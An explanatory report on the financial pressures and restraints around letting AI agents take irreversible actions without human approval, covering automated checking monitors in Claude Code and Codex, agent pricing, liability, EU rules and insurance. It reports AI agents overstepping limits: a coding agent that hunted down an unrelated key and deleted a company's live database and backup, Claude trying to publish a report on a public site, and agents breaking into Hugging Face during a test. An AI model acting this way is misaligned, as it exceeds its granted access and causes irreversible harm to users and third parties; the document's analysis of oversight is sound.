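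Nobody seems to have measured how much work moves too fast for a person to review each decision. Roughly 3% of American workers drive for a living, and the other cases employ far fewer people, so a few per cent of all work is a reasonable guess. The share of agents' current work is probably much smaller. Anthropic counted only 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, and many of those, such as emails to customers, could wait a few minutes for an employee to review them. For nearly all other work, the reason to remove the reviewer is that her time and the delay cost money.

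## How strongly does money push companies to let agents act irreversibly, and what holds them back?

The money a company saves by dropping reviews depends on which ones it drops. Suppose its agents make 100,000 tool calls a day and an employee needs half a minute to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 833 hours a day, or more than 100 full-time employees. If 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's count, one employee could review those 800 in less than seven hours. Even at five minutes each, those 800 reviews would take only 8% of the time needed to review every call for half a minute.

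A company that can tell which of an agent's calls are irreversible therefore has a strong financial reason to stop requiring approval for the others, but a much weaker reason to stop requiring it for the irreversible ones. That second reason is stronger when every task ends in an irreversible step, as it does for an agent that answers customers' emails.

### Experienced programmers approve less

The best data on how people stop approving each action come from Claude Code. Anthropic found in its February study that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The program asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people changing a setting they had never liked.

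Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action beforehand. This is a sensible way to supervise code edits, which people can undo, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file.

Humans were involved in 87% of calls on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones, but this compares different tasks at one time, so it doesn't show that supervision is declining. Anthropic reports that, among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen because better models needed less help.

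Many users also choose to skip approval for some commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule, which lets certain shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. These rules are often broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of them allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. Somebody who writes such a rule probably just wants to stop approving harmless scripts, but a Python script can also delete a database. Users who want fewer interruptions can therefore remove the check on irreversible actions without intending to.

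The financial incentive is higher output. Business customers who replaced manual approval with auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. This comparison doesn't show how much auto mode itself raises output, because the teams that adopt it may differ from the others. If they already shipped 15% more before they switched, auto mode would account for an increase of only about 9%.

A pull request is also a draft. Even if auto mode caused the whole 25%, the figure would measure what a company gains from letting an agent work uninterrupted until it has something to propose, not from letting it take the irreversible steps that may follow.

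### The new default still checks irreversible steps

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It also stopped charging those users for the extra computing that auto mode's checks require. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. Large organisations initially had to switch it on themselves, and Anthropic promised to warn their administrators before changing that.

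Auto mode's checking model is supposed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. Auto mode also ignores the broadest allow-rules, so the new default adds a check on dangerous actions for a user who had allowed every Python command. Users who used to read every prompt carefully lose some protection, but Anthropic's experiment with testers suggests they are rare.

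In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, where nobody could have made it private again once outsiders had read it. The checking model blocked the attempt, and Claude asked the user what to do.

So the change mostly removes approvals from recoverable actions, although some irreversible ones will get through. Agents that run for longer may attempt more dangerous commands, but at the catch rates in that experiment, auto mode would let more through than the testers did only if agents attempted nearly eight times as many.

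OpenAI has a similar system for its programming agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from inside the company. 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but an automated reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, and stopped and asked after the other three. By April, this mode accounted for most of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes).

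OpenAI's staff wanted fewer interruptions. But the system had already cut them from 720 to three, so letting the agent continue in those three cases too would have saved almost no time.

### Some sellers earn only when the agent finishes

Companies usually pay a monthly fee per employee for office software, so the seller earns the same whether its AI drafts a reply or sends it. Intercom instead introduced its customer-service agent Fin at 99 cents per resolved conversation and charged nothing when Fin handed a conversation to an employee. This kind of pricing gives the seller a direct financial reason to have the agent finish the job.

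That interest can conflict with the buyer's. Suppose the kitchenware company uses such an agent, and handing a conversation to an employee costs it four dollars in staff time, while a wrong answer costs it 50 dollars. The company saves money by letting the agent answer only if the chance of an error is below about 6%. The seller earns its 99 cents even when the answer is wrong, provided the customer doesn't come back to complain. A seller whose agent makes many mistakes will lose its clients, but rare and expensive mistakes may take a long time to show up.

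Still, resolving a support question seldom requires an irreversible action with serious consequences, so this kind of pricing pushes companies to automate small steps much more than large ones.

Meta has a similar plan for shopping. Its personal agent Muse, released in September 2026, can browse the web, send emails and book travel. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that shopping is its most common use and that the average purchase is over 200 dollars. Most people will use Muse for free, and Meta intends to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Sunny K S writes in *Meta's Muse AI* that Meta wants to make money from Muse sooner, through these fees and subscriptions. Meta spent almost 35 billion dollars on data centres and other equipment in the third quarter, and more cash left the company than came in.

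The fees would have to grow a great deal to matter to Meta. At a hypothetical rate of 3%, a $200 purchase would bring in $6. Meta would need about 105 million such purchases, or roughly ten per user, to earn 1% of that quarter's $63.1 billion in advertising revenue. It therefore has good reason to make buying as easy as possible.

Meta can collect its fee on a completed sale whether or not the user approves the purchase first. It loses only the sales that people abandon when asked for approval. If they abandon one in ten, fee income falls by 10%, and some of those purchases would have been returned anyway. Meta therefore has a reason to ask for approval less often, but a weaker one than if it earned nothing from approved purchases.

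### What OpenAI's Dots may do without asking

OpenAI launched a competing set of personal agents, called Dots, on September 29. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can keep working between conversations. The table combines the limits described in Riley's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026) and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) with the payment rules reported in Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026).

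| Situation | What a dot may do |
|---|---|
| **Nobody has given it a task.** | It may read the connected apps and look for ways to help, but it can't send messages or change anything. |
| **An action could affect the user's accounts or share information.** | It may act within the rules that the user has set, and only after an automated check. |
| **It wants to buy something through ChatGPT Wallet.** | It may prepare the order, but the user has to approve the items and the total, for example with a face or fingerprint scan. |

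Much of what OpenAI advertises doesn't require the agent to do anything irreversible. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Riley describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. In both cases, the user gets money he would otherwise have missed, and approving the action takes him only a few seconds.

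Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, had a similar experience over a few days of testing. His dot sorted his messages and warned him that a new flight would clash with a meeting request he hadn't read. He often had problems with permissions and didn't yet recommend the product, but it became his main way of using ChatGPT. In his account, the dot's most useful work was reading and warning. In December, Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* likewise distinguished between letting a dot find a better internet deal and letting it sign up with the new provider.

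OpenAI wants to loosen the rule for purchases. Constantin reports that the company expects users to eventually let agents make purchases on their own, within limits on spending, categories or periods. OpenAI takes no cut of the purchases for now, so it has less to gain from rushing this change than Meta would. A spending limit would keep the possible loss small, as it does for an agent that bids for advertising.

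Since November 18, dots have been available to large organisations that use ChatGPT unless an administrator opts out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. This gives many more people an agent that can act, but each user still chooses what it may do on its own.

OpenAI's products for companies go further than its consumer ones. It is testing specialist agents with their own credentials for jobs such as procurement and invoice processing. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) also describes a service called Decisions, which chooses in real time from a fixed set of outcomes supplied by the company, such as approving or rejecting a request. Some mistakes, such as wrongly rejecting a refund, are easy to correct the next day, but wrongly approving a password reset may not be.

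Some businesses refuse to deal with agents. According to Constantin, United Airlines has said it will stop agents from booking tickets, Amazon doesn't let them buy on its site, and Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking them too. Safety may not be the main motive, since a retailer that lets another company's agent do the shopping loses some contact with its customers, but blocking an agent from a website still prevents it from taking irreversible actions there.

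### Liability makes a company count other people's losses

Air Canada suggested to the tribunal in Jake Moffatt's case that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. That is a small sum for an airline, but a company that is liable for what its agent promises has a reason to check those promises.

Even a small chance of having to compensate customers can make it worthwhile for a company to review an agent's actions. In the earlier example of password resets, a wrong reset cost the company 200 dollars and the customer 5,000, and review by a good employee saved the company money only if its own loss was above 333 dollars. If customers recover their losses from the company in just 3% of cases, its average loss per wrong reset rises to 350 dollars, so review saves it money.

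Liability deters a company less when the potential damage exceeds what the company owns. A company worth $2 million that risks causing $50 million of damage to others can lose only its $2 million. Liability therefore deters the largest irreversible harms least, unless the law also holds someone with more money liable, such as the model's developer.

Two recent developments would extend developers' liability for what their agents do. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July security test in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has decided the case. In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make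 developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Only one Republican backs it so far, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Developers may already be preparing for such rules, but neither the suit nor the draft yet requires them to pay for an agent's mistakes.

### European rules protect the right to object or stop

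Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. A company can still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract or if the person explicitly consents, but the person can then demand that a human review it. This allows many decisions to be corrected later without requiring anyone to approve them first. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, an employee can grant it a week later, although by then the applicant may have lost the house.

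A company doesn't avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software suggests. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. European law can therefore treat a draft that nobody really checks as if the agent had acted directly.

The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by requiring that people be able to understand a system's output, override it and stop the system. It doesn't generally require them to approve each action, and the kitchenware company's email agent would not normally count as high-risk. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in late 2025, and in spring 2026 Parliament and the member states backed moving the start to December 2027 for uses such as hiring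 and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, the Act's oversight rules will do little over the next year to slow companies down.

New EU rules on product liability come sooner. They cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, including software. People can claim compensation if a defective program injures them, damages their property or destroys their private data. A business that loses its own database can't claim under these rules, so they don't cover many of the mistakes that agents make at work.

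### Insurers are reluctant to cover agents

A company can ignore a risk more easily if an insurer will pay for it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

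Insurers can handle a large loss at one client, but they worry about thousands of clients making claims at once because they all used the same model. A company whose policy excludes such losses must bear them itself, so it gains more from reviewing irreversible steps. But these exclusions are optional, and there is no public count of the policies that contain them. A company that hasn't read its new policy may also keep taking risks it wrongly believes are covered.

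Insurance could restrain companies more precisely if insurers made cover conditional on a person approving large payments and permanent deletions. They already do this for other risks, for example by requiring sprinklers in a warehouse.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Bad experiences can also make customers demand better safeguards. On April 24, 2026, a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage reservations. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when its login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a key that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file.

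The key gave full access to the company's account with its hosting provider, and the provider didn't ask for confirmation. The agent deleted the live database and the backup on the same volume. This took nine seconds, too little time for the founder, Jeremy Crane, to interrupt. His customers lost reservation records, and 30 hours later he was still working to restore their service.

Crane published a long, widely shared account of what happened. He had used a leading model and given it explicit safety rules, but he complained that there was no confirmation step and nothing separating the test system from the live one. So he objected more to what the agent could reach than to its working alone. We can't predict the market's reaction from one customer's anger, but it gives hosting providers and agent makers a commercial reason to require confirmation before permanent deletions.

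Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), puts human control above finishing a task. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under this principle, the PocketOS agent should have stopped at the login problem and reported it, and a programmer would have lost a few minutes.

The code is only a weak restraint for now. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide its models from 2027. Crane's agent also had safety rules, and they didn't stop it. Such a rule also puts a company that sells agents at a disadvantage, because customers comparing products will notice failed tasks more readily than prevented disasters.

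### Where the pressure is strongest

The strength of the pressure varies by field, because reviews take up different shares of the work and mistakes do different amounts of harm.

| Field | Reason to remove the person | What holds companies back |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer support** | Checking a short reply takes almost as long as writing it, and some sellers earn only from resolved cases. | Very little, because most errors are cheap to compensate. |
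| **Shopping** | Meta plans to earn a fee on each sale. | Payment approvals, and retailers that block agents. |
| **Software** | Approval prompts interrupt long sessions. | Automated checks on dangerous commands, and review before merging. |
| **Banking and broking** | Delays can lose trades, and staff are expensive. | Regulation, and firms that refuse access to agents. |
| **Medicine** | Doctors have little time. | Licensing, and gradual approval like Utah's. |

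Customer support probably faces the strongest financial pressure to let agents act irreversibly, relative to the restraints on it. Software has by far the best data, but those data measure how much people dislike interruptions rather than how much money is at stake. Settling that would require comparing what the same agent earns with and without a person approving its irreversible steps, and no seller has published such a comparison.

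Claims about demand are even weaker evidence. IBM, which sells AI systems and advice on using them, reports that 55% of organisations are developing or deploying what it calls an agentic operating model. That figure would include a company whose agents only prepare reports. Sytsma's growth estimate for RAND doesn't help either, because it measures the value of autonomy in general.

Companies seem to have little financial reason to remove human review from large, rare actions. An employee who spends ten minutes checking a $12,000 payment costs the company perhaps $10, less than 0.1% of the payment. Companies are more likely to lose this safeguard by accident, through an overly broad permission rule or a forgotten access key, than to decide it isn't worth the money.
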